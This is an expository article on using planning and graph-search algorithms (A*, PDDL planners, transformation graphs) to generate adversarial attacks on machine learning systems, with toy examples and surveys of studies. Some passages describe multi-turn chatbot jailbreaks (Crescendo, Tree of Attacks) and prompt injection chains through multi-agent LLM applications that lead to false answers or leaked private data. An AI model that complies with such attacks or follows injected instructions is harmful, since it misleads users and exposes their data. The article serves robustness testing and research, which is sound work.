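# Planning-based generation of adversarial attacks on machine learning systems

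## What attack planning is and where it came from

Planning-based generation of adversarial attacks uses search algorithms to find a sequence of steps that makes a machine learning system fail. The system under attack is called the target, and the program that searches for the sequence is called an attack planner. For example, a spam filter might let a fraudulent message through, a game-playing program might lose a game it should have won, or a chatbot might comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers use attack planners to test systems, since the least effort needed for a successful sequence measures how hard the target is to break.

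Planning-based attack generation combines two older fields. Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on systems that learn from data, and provides the terms for describing what an attacker may know and change. Automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, provides the algorithms. Attacks on planners themselves are a separate subject. In *Adversarial Planning*, for instance, Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues (2022) delete a few of the actions available to a route-finding program so that its routes become longer or disappear.

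### Attacks on machine learning

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out a standard vocabulary on behalf of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training by adding doctored examples or tampering with the model's parameters. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and alters the input until the model gives a wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example. It usually has to stay close to the original in some sense. For example, a person should still recognise an altered photograph, and an altered malicious program should still run. Attack planners work almost entirely on evasion attacks.

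A classifier gives one answer per input, but an agent that drives a car or plays a game acts repeatedly, and each action changes what it meets next. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, separates attacks on such an agent's observations from attacks on the dynamics of its environment. An observation attack falsifies what the agent perceives without changing the environment, for example by corrupting the signal from a car's camera. A dynamics attack changes what happens in the environment, for example by making nearby vehicles alter their speed when the car begins to change lanes. An opponent in a board game also works through the dynamics, using only legal moves. A false observation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the agent's decision at that moment, whereas a change to the environment carries over into everything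 that follows.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the target's architecture and parameters and, under NIST's (2025) definition, its training data. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be confidence scores or only labels. Grey-box access falls between the two, as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Testers deliberately make the strong assumption of white-box access to learn how the target fares in the worst case. Black-box attackers must query the target repeatedly, though recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier.

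An attacker who cannot see inside the target may also train a substitute, develop an attack against it, and try that attack on the target. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) tested this approach on neural networks trained to play four Atari games. The substitute either differed from the target only in its training run and random starting weights or was trained with a different algorithm. The attacks did less damage when the attacker knew less about the target, but in most games even those developed on a substitute trained with a different algorithm lowered scores significantly.

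Access also matters to an attack planner because the planner must predict how the target will respond to steps it has not yet taken. With white-box access, it can test those steps on a copy of the target. Without such access, it must query the real system or build an imitation, in which case the imitation's accuracy limits the quality of its plans.

### Planning

Suppose that a woman walks home from a railway station, and that a canal lies between the station and her house. Her position at any moment is the state. Walking to the next corner is an action, and the minutes it takes are its cost. The goal is to stand at her own front door. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state that meets the goal. If each action $A_i$ turns the state $S_{i-1}$ into $S_i = f(S_{i-1}, A_i)$, the planner looks for a sequence that ends in a goal state $S_n$ and has the smallest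 total cost

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(S_{i-1}, A_i).$$

The drawbridge over the canal is six minutes from the station, and her door is four minutes beyond it. Going through a tunnel instead takes fourteen minutes in all, so the fastest plan is to cross the bridge, which takes ten.

Two routes can be compared by hand, but in a city with thousands of corners a program needs a way to decide where to search first. A heuristic helps by estimating the remaining cost from a given state. One good heuristic here is the time it would take to walk to her door in a straight line, say eight minutes from the station. No route can be shorter than the straight line, so this estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, and planners call such a heuristic admissible. A fixed estimate of ten minutes from anywhere in town is also a heuristic, but it is far too high on her own street, and a search that relied on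 it could return an unnecessarily long route.

If the drawbridge is up one time in four, and she cannot know in advance whether it will be, the problem becomes a Markov decision process. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Quantities to be minimized are treated as negative rewards, so a minute of walking is worth −1.

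A fixed list of actions is no longer the best she can do. She wants a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The value function of a policy $\pi$ gives the reward that she can expect from a state onwards if she follows it:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \,\Big|\, s_t = s\Big].$$

Suppose waiting for the bridge to come down takes eight minutes, and getting home from the bridge through the tunnel takes nine. If she always waits, the walk takes an average of $6 + \tfrac34 \cdot 4 + \tfrac14 \cdot (8+4) = 12$ minutes. If she takes the tunnel whenever the bridge is up, the average is $6 + \tfrac34 \cdot 4 + \tfrac14 \cdot 9 = 11.25$ minutes. With $\gamma = 1$, the value of the station is therefore −12 under the waiting policy and −11.25 under the tunnel policy.

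An ordinary classifier returns the same answer whenever it receives the same input, so a fixed plan that works against it once will work again. A chatbot that samples its words at random can respond differently to the same input, so an attacker has to be ready for more than one reply.

### Where planning begins

Plenty of attacks involve no planning at all. The best-known is the fast gradient sign method, which NIST describes as a single iteration of gradient descent. Let $J(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$, that is, a number that grows as the model's answer to the input $x$ departs from the correct answer $y$. The attacker adds to the image the perturbation

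$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

which moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the image, this would be the most harmful change of its size. It is not linear, but the approximation is often good enough. Huang and colleagues used the method against their Atari players by treating each player's preferred move as the correct answer. In many cases an $\epsilon$ of 0.001, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. (So small a change vanishes when the picture is stored in the usual 8 bits per pixel, so an attacker would have to reach the numbers inside the program and could not do it by altering the screen.)

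The game lasts many frames, but the formula uses only the current one and doesn't account for where the ball will be a second later. It takes a single gradient step. Methods that take many small gradient steps aren't planning either, because they follow one path and never compare two possible continuations.

A trained attacker is harder to classify. It is an agent that learns a policy by playing repeatedly against the target, which is part of its environment. Because the rewards it learns from include late ones, it can learn to prepare a trap many moves ahead. But during the attack it only uses the current situation to produce the next action, so it is not planning, however good its policy may be. The same is true of the woman who takes the tunnel out of habit whenever the bridge is up, without considering how long each route takes.

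A program is planning when it predicts where several sequences of actions would lead, compares the outcomes and acts on the comparison. Moerland and colleagues use two criteria to distinguish planning from reinforcement learning, the family of methods that produces trained attackers. A planning algorithm has a model that it can query about any state and action, in any order, and it stores only a local solution, valid for the states it has just considered. Reinforcement learning stores a global solution that covers all states.

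On these criteria, some famous programs fall between the two. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, searches ahead with a model but also keeps a trained network that applies to every position. Moerland and colleagues class it as model-based reinforcement learning. Several attack planners also use a trained network to guide their search, so a strict reading of the definition would not count them as planners. That seems too strict for judging a robustness test, where the useful thing to know is whether the attack compared possible futures before acting. A search guided by a trained network does compare them.

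*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) instead uses search during training to produce an attacking policy. It grows trees of possible dialogues with a language model and prunes the poor branches. The border between planning and simple optimisation is also blurred. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, point out that hill climbing, which takes the best-looking next step and discards the alternatives, is a graph search with a candidate list of size one. Whether a program counts as a planner is therefore a matter of degree, depending on how many alternatives it keeps.

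### Why sequences matter

An attacker with white-box access to an image model often has little reason to plan. Pixel values vary smoothly enough for a gradient to be meaningful, and nearly any small change to an image produces another image. Words are discrete, so no word lies a tenth of the way from "free" to "invoice", and an attacker cannot tell what to write from a gradient that points in that direction.

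Discrete inputs tend to come with constraints. A malicious program, for example, must still run after the attacker changes it. Kulynych and colleagues argue that attacks in such domains shouldn't be measured in the usual way, as a distance between two lists of numbers, because many nearby lists don't correspond to anything that could exist. This measure also ignores the money or effort each change requires. Their toy example is a detector of automated Twitter accounts that uses an account's age and number of replies. The attacker can raise or lower either number by one, with each change assigned a cost of one, and wants the shortest series of changes that makes the detector classify the bot as a person.

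Writing the attack as a series of permitted changes avoids a problem with attacks on numerical features, where an attacker may compute the ideal features for a piece of malware but be unable to produce any program that has them. If the attacker can really carry out every step of a plan, the final input is feasible, and the plan is also the instructions for making it. This guarantee holds only to the extent that the permitted changes accurately reflect what the attacker can do. In the toy example, one permitted change makes an account a day older, which in practice requires waiting a day or buying an older account.

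The other reason is that an attack on a target that acts or converses unfolds over time, and a step may be necessary even if it does no visible harm. *Value Probes* (2026) describes Crescendo, an attack on chatbots that opens with innocuous questions about a topic and builds on the chatbot's own replies, so that no single message looks like an attack. A program that scored each message by its immediate effect would have no basis for choosing the early ones.

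However, looking ahead takes a lot of computation. With ten possible actions at each step, there are ten billion sequences of length ten, and examining each one may require calls to the target. Most of the ingenuity in the field goes into reducing the number of sequences the planner has to examine.

### From computer networks to conversations

NIST traces evasion to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and to 2004, when two groups showed that adversarial examples exist for the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, groups led by Szegedy and Biggio independently found how to generate such examples with gradients, and gradient-based methods dominated the field for some years.

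By then, planners had already generated attacks on models of computer networks. *Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning* (Boddy, Gohde and colleagues, 2005) used a general-purpose planner to work out how a malicious employee might reach a secret document on a modelled office network. The plans had twenty to fifty steps and typically took less than a second to find. The aim was to help administrators see which weaknesses to close. Nothing in that network had learned its behaviour from data, and the researchers specified each action's requirements and effects by hand. A machine learning system comes with no such description, so an attack planner has to discover the effects of its actions by running the target or something that resembles it.

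In 2018 Kulynych and colleagues used the A* graph search algorithm to find attacks on classifiers with provably minimal cost. They presented their framework as a generalisation of many earlier attacks on discrete inputs, which were graph searches but had not been described that way. Huang and colleagues had attacked game-playing programs one frame at a time in 2017. An attack that plans a whole sequence of moves for such a program followed later that year.

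Attack planning spread to language models starting in 2023. That year, Tree of Thoughts and several other methods improved a model's reasoning by searching over its intermediate steps, and attackers soon applied the same idea to prompts. In Tree of Attacks, one language model proposes rewordings of a request, which branch into a tree, and another model prunes the unpromising ones. *Value Probes* notes that these branches are versions of a single prompt, not turns of a conversation. Searches in which each branch is a further turn of the dialogue are more recent. *Value Probes*, from October 2026, is among the newest of these and combines a learned value function with beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the best-ranked candidates at each depth.

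## How an attack is written as a planning problem

Before an attack planner can search, it needs a description of the starting state, the actions available to the attacker, the effects of each action and the test for success. Each possible input to the target can be a state, in which case an action changes the input, for example by adding a word to a message. A state can also be a list of facts about the target and its surroundings, such as which accounts the attacker controls. An action is then defined by the facts it requires and the facts it changes. Attacks on classifiers mostly use inputs as states, while planners for attacks on computer networks mostly use facts.

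### Inputs as nodes and changes as edges

Kulynych and colleagues describe the attacker's options with a transformation graph $G = (V, E, \omega)$. Every node in $V$ is an input the attacker could produce. An edge in $E$ from $x$ to $x'$ means the attacker can turn $x$ into $x'$ in one step, and its positive weight $\omega(x, x')$ is the cost of that step. A plan is a path through the graph, and its cost is the sum of the weights along it.

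$C_G(x, x')$ is the lowest cost of any path from $x$ to $x'$. If no path leads from $x$ to another input, the attacker cannot produce that input from $x$, however similar the two look.

The planner also needs a goal predicate, a test that is true of the inputs on which the attack has succeeded and false of all others. Let $p(x)$ be the target's confidence, from 0 to 1, that $x$ belongs to class 1. An attacker who wants the answer 1 has succeeded at $x'$ if $p(x') > l$, and an attacker who wants the answer 0 has succeeded if $p(x') \le 1 - l$. The attacker chooses the confidence level $l$. The minimal adversarial cost of $x$ is the cost of the cheapest success:

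$$c^* = \min_{x' \in V} C_G(x, x') \quad \text{such that } \mathrm{goal}(x') \text{ is true}.$$

If the target answers 1 whenever its confidence is above 0.5, then $l = 0.5$ only requires a changed answer, while $l = 0.9$ requires the target to be about 90% sure of the wrong one. The extra margin helps an attacker who planned against an imperfect copy of the target. Kulynych and colleagues write that setting $l$ to the target's own threshold merely flips the decision, but by their formula this holds in both directions only when the threshold is 0.5. For example, if a filter blocks messages scored above 0.8, a message gets through at 0.8 or below, but the formula with $l = 0.8$ requires a score of 0.2 or below.

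In the toy Twitter example, each node pairs an age with a number of replies, and four edges lead out of it. Adding two days and one reply costs 3. The attacker can make these changes in three different orders, and all three end at the same node, so a planner that remembers where it has been only has to examine that node once. This saves an enormous amount of work. If each number may move by at most thirty in either direction, the graph has $61 \times 61 = 3{,}721$ nodes, but there are $4^{30}$ sequences of thirty changes, which is more than a billion billion. (Kulynych and colleagues give $4^{30}$ as an upper bound on the number of nodes, which is correct but very loose.)

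The edge weights don't have to be equal. They can be prices, for example when an old account is expensive to buy and replies are cheap to post, and $c^*$ is then the amount of money the attacker must spend. The graph describes only the attacker, and the target is involved only in the goal predicate, so a tester can use the same graph against several targets and compare the cost of attacking each one.

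The tester has to define the graph before the attack begins, and the accuracy of $c^*$ depends on that definition. If the graph lacks an edge that real attackers have, the true cost may be lower than $c^*$, and the target will look safer than it is. If the graph includes an edge that no attacker could follow, $c^*$ may be too low, and the target will look less safe than it is. Even with a perfect graph, a successful plan gives only an upper bound on $c^*$ unless it is known to have the lowest cost. Claiming that an attack costs at least a certain amount requires a lower bound, which is harder to obtain.

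### Real objects and feature vectors

The Twitter detector receives two numbers, which an attacker can change only by changing an account. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury et al., 2019) distinguishes the problem space from the feature space. The problem space $\mathcal{Z}$ contains real objects, such as programs, documents or accounts. The feature space $\mathcal{X}$ contains the lists of numbers that a classifier works on. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns each object $z$ into its feature vector $x = \varphi(z)$. For a program, the vector might record which permissions the program requests and which system functions it calls.

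An attack in feature space looks for a change $\delta$ such that the target misclassifies $x + \delta$. The attacker then has to find an object whose features are exactly $x + \delta$, which researchers call the inverse feature-mapping problem. Such an object may not exist. Suppose that a spam filter counts the words and characters in a message. No message matches the vector (10 words, 5 characters), because ten words need more than five characters. A vast number of messages match the vector (10 words, 60 characters), so the vector alone doesn't determine which one the attacker should write.

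Translating a change in features back into a change in the input is rarely a problem for images, because the features are often the pixels themselves and an attacker can set each pixel separately. Even if a network computes its own features, an attacker can often follow the gradient back through it to the pixels. The translation is harder for software, because its feature mapping typically has neither an inverse nor a usable gradient. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning over six years, of which roughly 40 dealt with malware, and many of those 40 worked only in feature space.

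They define a problem-space attack as a sequence of transformations $T_1, \dots, T_n$, each of which turns one object into another. The attacker looks for a sequence that makes the target misclassify the final object, so this is a planning problem whose states are real objects. The tester has to state four kinds of constraint:

- which transformations are available, for example only adding code and never removing it;
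- which behaviour of the object the attack must preserve;
- what the object must look like to a person who inspects it;
- which routine cleaning steps the attack must survive, such as the removal of code that never runs.

No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define preserved behaviour by a suite of tests that both the original and modified objects must pass. An attack can therefore count as successful even if it breaks something the tests don't cover. Checking whether an object looks natural may require a human judge, which is impractical at every step of planning.

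These conditions apply only to the finished object. A plan may pass through a program that doesn't run, as long as a later step repairs it. A planner that discards every broken program would miss such plans, but one that keeps them all has many more states to examine.

Changes to real objects also have by-products. To add a function call to a program, the attacker may have to add valid parameters and import the code that the call depends on, and each addition may alter further features. Pierazzi and colleagues call the result the side-effect vector $\eta$. If the ideal feature-space change is $\delta^*$, the real object ends up at

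$$\varphi(T_n(\cdots T_1(z))) = x + \delta^* + \eta.$$

The side effects may help or hinder the attack. Inserting the same piece of code into two programs can produce different values of $\eta$. The Twitter graph, for example, has edges that make an account one day younger. An attacker can't make an existing account younger, but could replace it with a newer one, which would have its own number of replies. To predict the result of an action correctly, a planner generally has to keep a copy of the actual object, apply each change to it and recompute the features.

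Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if no feature-space attack exists under a set of constraints, no problem-space attack exists either, provided that the constraints allow every change a real transformation could make. A proof that a classifier is robust in feature space therefore also holds for real objects, but a weakness found there carries over only if the attacker has transformations that can produce every permitted feature change exactly. Feature-space attacks can also exaggerate how badly the target fails. If an attacker finds the permitted feature vector on which the target is most confidently wrong, no real object that obeys the constraints will make the target more confidently wrong.

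The nodes of a transformation graph can be real objects or feature vectors. If they are real objects, an attacker could carry out every path. Searching over feature vectors takes much less computation, but a path found this way isn't known to be feasible until someone builds the object that its final vector describes.

### Actions with preconditions and effects

Some attacks involve more than changing an input. An attacker may first acquire an account, wait, gain somebody's trust or influence what the target learns next. Such attacks are usually described to a planner in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation from 1998. A PDDL description has a domain file, which lists the kinds of fact and the actions, and a problem file, which lists the objects, the initial facts and the goal. *Automated Post-Exploitation Attack Chain Exploration* (2026) uses this format to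 plan attacks on ordinary computers.

A state is the set of facts that are currently true. Each action $a$ has preconditions $\mathrm{pre}(a)$, facts that it makes true, $\mathrm{add}(a)$, and facts that it makes false, $\mathrm{del}(a)$. In the simplest version of the language, the planner may use $a$ in state $s$ if $\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and the next state is

$$s' = \big(s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)\big) \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

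Thirty facts allow more than a billion combinations, but nobody has to list them because the planner computes each new state as needed.

An imaginary mail service has a filter that retrains every night on users' reports of misfiled messages. The service only counts reports from accounts in good standing, and an account that files a report has to rebuild its standing before its next report counts. The filter classifies messages by sender and wording. It will accept the attacker's message after it has retrained on one report about the sender and one about the wording.

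| Action | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build standing | nothing | good standing | nothing |
| Report wording | good standing | wording reported | good standing |
| Report sender | good standing | sender reported | good standing |
| Retrain | wording reported, sender reported | filter lenient | nothing |
| Send message | filter lenient | message delivered | nothing |

In PDDL, the second action looks like this:

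```
(:action report-wording
  :precondition (good-standing)
  :effect (and (wording-reported)
               (not (good-standing))))
```

None of the facts is true at the start, and the goal is for the message to be delivered. The shortest plan has six steps because the attacker has to build standing twice.

| Step | Facts true afterwards | Estimated steps left | Actual steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
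| Start | none | 5 | 6 |
| 1. Build standing | good standing | 4 | 5 |
| 2. Report wording | wording reported | 4 | 4 |
| 3. Build standing | wording reported, good standing | 3 | 3 |
| 4. Report sender | wording reported, sender reported | 2 | 2 |
| 5. Retrain | both reports, filter lenient | 1 | 1 |
| 6. Send message | both reports, filter lenient, message delivered | 0 | 0 |

The planner gets its estimates from a widely used heuristic, which assumes that actions never make a fact false. If the attacker kept his good standing after filing a report, he could build it once and file both reports, so five steps would be enough from the start. This simplified problem is much easier to solve because no action can undo earlier progress. The planner solves it again from each state it considers and uses the length of the solution as its estimate.

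Any plan that works in the real problem also works in the simplified one, provided preconditions only require facts to be true. The shortest simplified plan is therefore never longer than the shortest real plan, which makes its length an admissible heuristic. But finding the shortest simplified plan is hard, so fast planners accept any reasonably short one they can find quickly. Their estimates can then be too high, so the plans they produce are no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

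The example also shows how the heuristic can mislead a search. After the first step the estimate is 4, and no available action lowers it immediately. Filing a report brings the goal closer but uses up the attacker's good standing, so the estimate stays at 4. A program that only accepted immediate improvements would stop there. The planner METRIC-FF uses enhanced hill climbing, which in this situation looks further ahead until it finds a state with a lower estimate. Here it would find such a state two steps later, once the attacker has filed a report and rebuilt his standing.

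One of the five actions is retraining, which the mail service controls. A classical planner has no separate way to represent other people's decisions, so the modeller writes retraining as one more action that the planner can place wherever it helps the attack. The resulting plan shows that the attack could succeed if the mail service retrained at the right time, but not how likely that is.

### An office network with a dishonest employee

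Somebody has to write down a lot of detail for such a planner. To model an office network, Boddy and colleagues wrote a PDDL domain with more than 25 types of object, 124 predicates (templates for facts, such as "this person knows this password") and 56 actions. It covered rooms, keys and trust between colleagues as well as computers, and a typical problem contained 200 to 300 facts. An analyst could use METRIC-FF to find a plan with the least risk of detection, or set a limit on that risk.

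The researchers used the planner to find weaknesses one after another. The scenario had four computers, a firewall between two parts of the network, a dishonest employee named Bob, an ordinary user and an administrator. Whenever the planner found a way for Bob to read the secret document, the researchers changed one or two lines of the model to block it and ran the planner again. After seven rounds, the planner found no more attacks for Bob. The researchers then made the administrator dishonest too, and the planner found two more attacks.

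The nine plans had 18 to 44 steps and took 0.67 to 4.77 seconds to find, six of them less than a second. The longest plan took the most time because enhanced hill climbing failed and METRIC-FF switched to a slower search that tries every possibility. If that search finishes without finding a plan, the model contains none, though a real employee might know a trick that nobody wrote into the model.

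In one of the attacks, Bob waits for the administrator to log in, then intercepts the password. The administrator's actions are steps in the plan, just as retraining is a step in the mail example. Boddy and colleagues acknowledge that their plans do not include likelihoods and list probabilistic planning as future work.

The researchers found it harder to build the model than to search for plans. When the actions were too abstract, the planner returned useless two-step plans in which the attacker gains control of a server and then reads the document. When the actions described individual network packets, the plans were full of trivial details, took far longer to find and became outdated whenever the network changed. The researchers settled on an intermediate level with the help of security experts, who still thought the model was too small. Informal estimates were that a realistic model would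 need to be about ten times as large, with plans two to five times as long.

Another difficulty was the number of concrete actions. Before it begins to search, METRIC-FF replaces every variable in an action with every suitable object. One action for passing a document between computers had nine variables, so with only three candidates for each, it produced $3^9 = 19{,}683$ concrete actions. Boddy and colleagues split it into two actions with five and six variables, which reduced the number to $3^5 + 3^6 = 972$. They described deciding where to split as "more a matter of art than algorithm". The split made planning faster, but the model became less natural because it needed extra facts to force the planner to carry out the two halves together.

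Even so, the number of concrete actions eventually grew too large for the planner to handle quickly. With 83 objects in the model, there were 7,433 concrete actions and a plan took 0.64 seconds. With 172 objects, it took 6.7 seconds. With 231 objects, there were nearly 200,000 concrete actions and the run took 157 seconds, much of it because the computer had run out of memory and was using its disk. The search took little of this time, partly because the researchers had adjusted the model until enhanced hill climbing worked well on it. The running times are therefore weak evidence of how the planner would perform on an untuned model.

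Actions also depend on one another in ways that are easy to overlook. Suppose a modeller adds an action that recovers secrets from a computer's disk. For it to work correctly, every existing action that might leave a secret on the disk must now list that as an effect. Boddy and colleagues experimented with general rules from which a program could derive such side effects, for example that a key someone is carrying is no longer in the room.

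### Having language models write the actions

*CVE2AP* (Cui, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026) tested whether language models could take over this work. The researchers gave models short public descriptions of software vulnerabilities and asked for a PDDL domain in which an attack leads from the exposed weakness to its consequence. Experts had already written a reference version for each of the 21 vulnerabilities used. The researchers tested six models in twelve configurations, which varied in how many worked examples the prompt contained, whether it used a template and whether the model received error messages. In half of the configurations, METRIC-FF checked each output, and the model had up to three chances to correct the reported errors.

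The best model, GPT-5.5, produced valid PDDL in 86.9% of cases and a domain with at least one plan in 78.6%. Qwen3-32B, the largest of the four models the researchers ran locally, did so in 39.7% of cases and produced a domain with a plan in about a third. Error messages helped most, raising the share of valid files by up to 49 percentage points and the share with a plan by up to 41 points.

It is less clear whether the files described the right attack. Another language model, acting as an expert judge, approved 93.1% of GPT-5.5's outputs, but only 53.8% passed a text-similarity measure that compares numerical representations of meaning. If all the percentages refer to the same outputs, the judge must have approved at least 14% of them even though METRIC-FF could find no plan there, which suggests the judge was lenient. Neither measure involved carrying out an attack. Solvability is also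 a modest test, since a program generated the starting facts and goal from the model's own domain file. A plan shows that the actions fit together, but they may still misdescribe the software. Cui and colleagues gave the models no feedback on meaning. Every domain covered a single vulnerability, so their experiments don't show whether a model could describe how several combine.

*Symbolic Attack Chain Generation from Atomic Red Team Techniques* (Varunsegar, 2026) tested such descriptions against what happened when the attacks were run. The study took sixteen known attack techniques from a public library of security tests and ran the tests on an isolated virtual machine. A language model translated the results into preconditions and effects, which a person then checked. Of the 808 predicates, 89 needed correction. The Fast Downward planner did all the planning.

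The study's main question was how finely a model has to divide its facts. Varunsegar compared the nine categories used by an earlier system, AURORA, with a scheme of five. Fast Downward solved 13 of the 16 techniques under both schemes. However, the results could not have differed, because the two domains differed only in their category labels, which the planner doesn't use. Varunsegar acknowledges this and treats the comparison as a check for copying errors. A separate count showed that the nine categories drew a useful distinction in one of the 16 techniques.

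One technique requires administrator rights on another computer, so the obvious precondition is that the attacker's account has them. In testing, an account with those rights still failed when it tried to use them over the network. Varunsegar repeated the test with the same command and account but changed one security setting on the receiving computer, and the command succeeded. A domain without a fact for that setting would have produced a plan that passed every automatic check and failed in practice. Adding more categories would not have fixed this, because the missing fact only came to light when somebody ran the attack.

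The limits of the collection also affect what the result of 13 out of 16 shows. Nine of the solved techniques had plans with a single action. The other four formed one chain, and to put its steps in the intended order, Varunsegar had to add a precondition that the tests didn't support. One step had failed in all eleven of its tests and appears in the plan only because the domain contains a placeholder precondition for it. Tests of isolated techniques show what each one needs and does, but not whether one technique creates the conditions that the next one needs.

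### Symbolic planning against machine learning systems

Very little of this work targets machine learning systems. Boddy and colleagues, Cui and colleagues and Varunsegar all describe attacks on ordinary software and networks, and a language model at most helps to write the description. In *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026), language models are on the attacking side, and a logical model of the network is meant to guide their choices. No PDDL planner for attacking machine learning models appears to have been published, at least since mid-2025.

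One likely reason is that nobody can write down the effects of the actions with confidence. In the mail example, the modeller assumed that one report about the wording and one about the sender would make the filter lenient. A tester would want to find out how many reports a real filter takes, and that depends on the training data, the learning algorithm and the message. A transformation graph avoids the problem because its goal predicate runs the classifier and uses the result. PDDL is better suited to describing what surrounds the model, such as accounts, permissions and message routes.

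The closest existing work, *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on those surroundings. It analyses applications made up of several language-model agents, programs that use a language model to decide what to do and can use tools such as a web browser or a mailbox. It describes these applications in the logic language Datalog rather than PDDL, by extending MulVAL, a program for analysing networks. Facts record which agent receives the user's input, which agents pass data to each other, which language model each one runs on and which safeguards are missing. Rules describe how one weakness leads to another. For example, an agent is open to injected instructions if it accepts input from users, its language model is known to be vulnerable to them and nothing filters the input. MulVAL applies the rules until no new facts follow and draws the result as an attack graph, which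 shows every chain of steps that the rules allow.

MulVAL's rules add facts but never remove them, so its attack graphs make the same simplification as the heuristic that ignores what actions undo. In the mail example, the graph would show that the attacker can get the message delivered, but not that he has to build his standing twice. The graph could also show an attack that is impossible because it requires two conditions that cannot hold at the same time.

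Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on two applications, both running on GPT-4o-mini. One is a trip planner in which three agents work in sequence. In its attack graph, injected instructions reach the first agent, the second consults an untrusted source, and the third gives the traveller false information. The other is an email assistant whose agents fetch, sort and answer messages, and its graph ends with the disclosure of private data. The researchers had worked out both attacks themselves and written rules to represent them, so the graphs show that the notation can express such attacks, but not whether it would uncover one its users hadn't thought of.

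The method ranks paths by multiplying the success rates of their steps, which assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. The rates come from a database that Gandhi and colleagues compiled from three papers and their own experiments, with 44 records covering 37 versions of language models. Most published rates describe standalone models, but Gandhi and colleagues cite evidence that agents with web access are more vulnerable. They leave the question of whether the method can handle larger applications for future work.

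*DREAM* (2025) takes a step towards planning attacks on AI models with a library of explicit actions. It contains 1,986 small attack actions across 349 environments, each a structured record with everything needed to carry it out. Some actions gather information about the system under test, and others alter the system to prepare for a later step. Because language models generated the library, it is far larger than the set of 56 actions that Boddy and colleagues defined. However, an action is useful to a planner only if its recorded effect matches what the target really does.

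## Cheapest attacks and heuristics that never overestimate

An attack planner aimed at a classifier can run the classifier on every input it reaches, so it doesn't have to rely on recorded effects. But to show that fooling a fraud detector costs at least fifty dollars, the planner has to rule out every cheaper plan in the transformation graph. Some graph searches can do this without examining all the plans.

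### One algorithm with different scores

Most of these searches are versions of best-first search. The planner keeps an open list of inputs it has reached but not yet explored. In each round, it removes the input with the lowest score from the list and checks whether the attack has succeeded there. If not, it expands the input by generating every input one action away and adding those to the list.

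Let $g(x)$ be the lowest cost of any path found so far to $x$, and $h(x)$ the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. Four well-known algorithms differ only in how they combine $g$ and $h$.

| Algorithm | Score of an input |
|---|---|
| Uniform-cost search | $g(x)$ |
| Greedy best-first search | $h(x)$ |
| A* | $g(x) + h(x)$ |
| Weighted A* | $g(x) + \varepsilon h(x)$, with $\varepsilon > 1$ |

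(The corresponding table by Kulynych and colleagues adds only the cost of the latest step where standard A* adds the cost of the whole path so far. The guarantees below are for the standard version.)

Suppose a classifier computes the score $2a + b - 7$ from two whole numbers, $a$ and $b$. The attacker starts at $a = 0$, $b = 0$, can raise or lower either number by one at a cost of 1, and wants a score of at least 0. The score starts at $-7$ and no step adds more than 2, so three steps are too few. Four steps are enough, because the attacker can raise $a$ to 4, or raise $a$ to 3 and $b$ to 1. The minimal adversarial cost is therefore 4.

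Uniform-cost search expands inputs in order of their cost from the start. It has to expand all 25 inputs with a cost below 4, including those where the attacker has moved in the wrong direction, before it takes a successful input off the list. It always returns a lowest-cost attack because it has already examined every input with a lower cost.

Greedy search ignores the cost of the changes already made. If raising $a$ cost 3 and raising $b$ cost 1, a greedy search guided by the classifier's score would raise $a$ four times, for a total cost of 12, although raising $b$ seven times would cost only 7.

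A* takes both costs into account. With unit costs again, a sensible estimate of the remaining cost is $(7 - 2a - b)/2$, the missing score divided by the most that one step can add. At the start this is 3.5. Raising $a$ adds 1 to the cost so far and lowers the estimate by 1, so the total stays at 3.5. Raising $b$ also adds 1 but lowers the estimate by only a half, so the total rises to 4. A* therefore raises $a$ three times before trying anything else. If it breaks ties in favour of successful inputs, it finds the answer after four expansions instead of 25.

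Hill climbing and beam search are best-first search with a limit on the length of the open list. Kulynych and colleagues recast eight earlier attacks on text classifiers, malware detectors and other targets in this form. Five were hill climbing, and only one, an exhaustive search, was certain to find the cheapest attack.

Merging paths that lead to the same input greatly reduces the running time. In the toy Twitter example, Kulynych and colleagues estimate that a full search could take 36 years at a nanosecond per expansion, based on their loose upper bound of $4^{30}$ nodes. Expanding each of the 3,721 actual nodes once would take under four microseconds.

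To merge duplicates, the planner records the lowest cost at which it has reached each input. If a new path reaches the same input at an equal or higher cost, the planner discards it. If the new path has a lower cost, the planner updates the record and, if it has already expanded the input, puts it back on the open list. The planner can still find a lowest-cost attack after discarding paths this way, because the attacker's remaining options depend only on the current input, not on the path to it.

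### Why A* returns the cheapest attack

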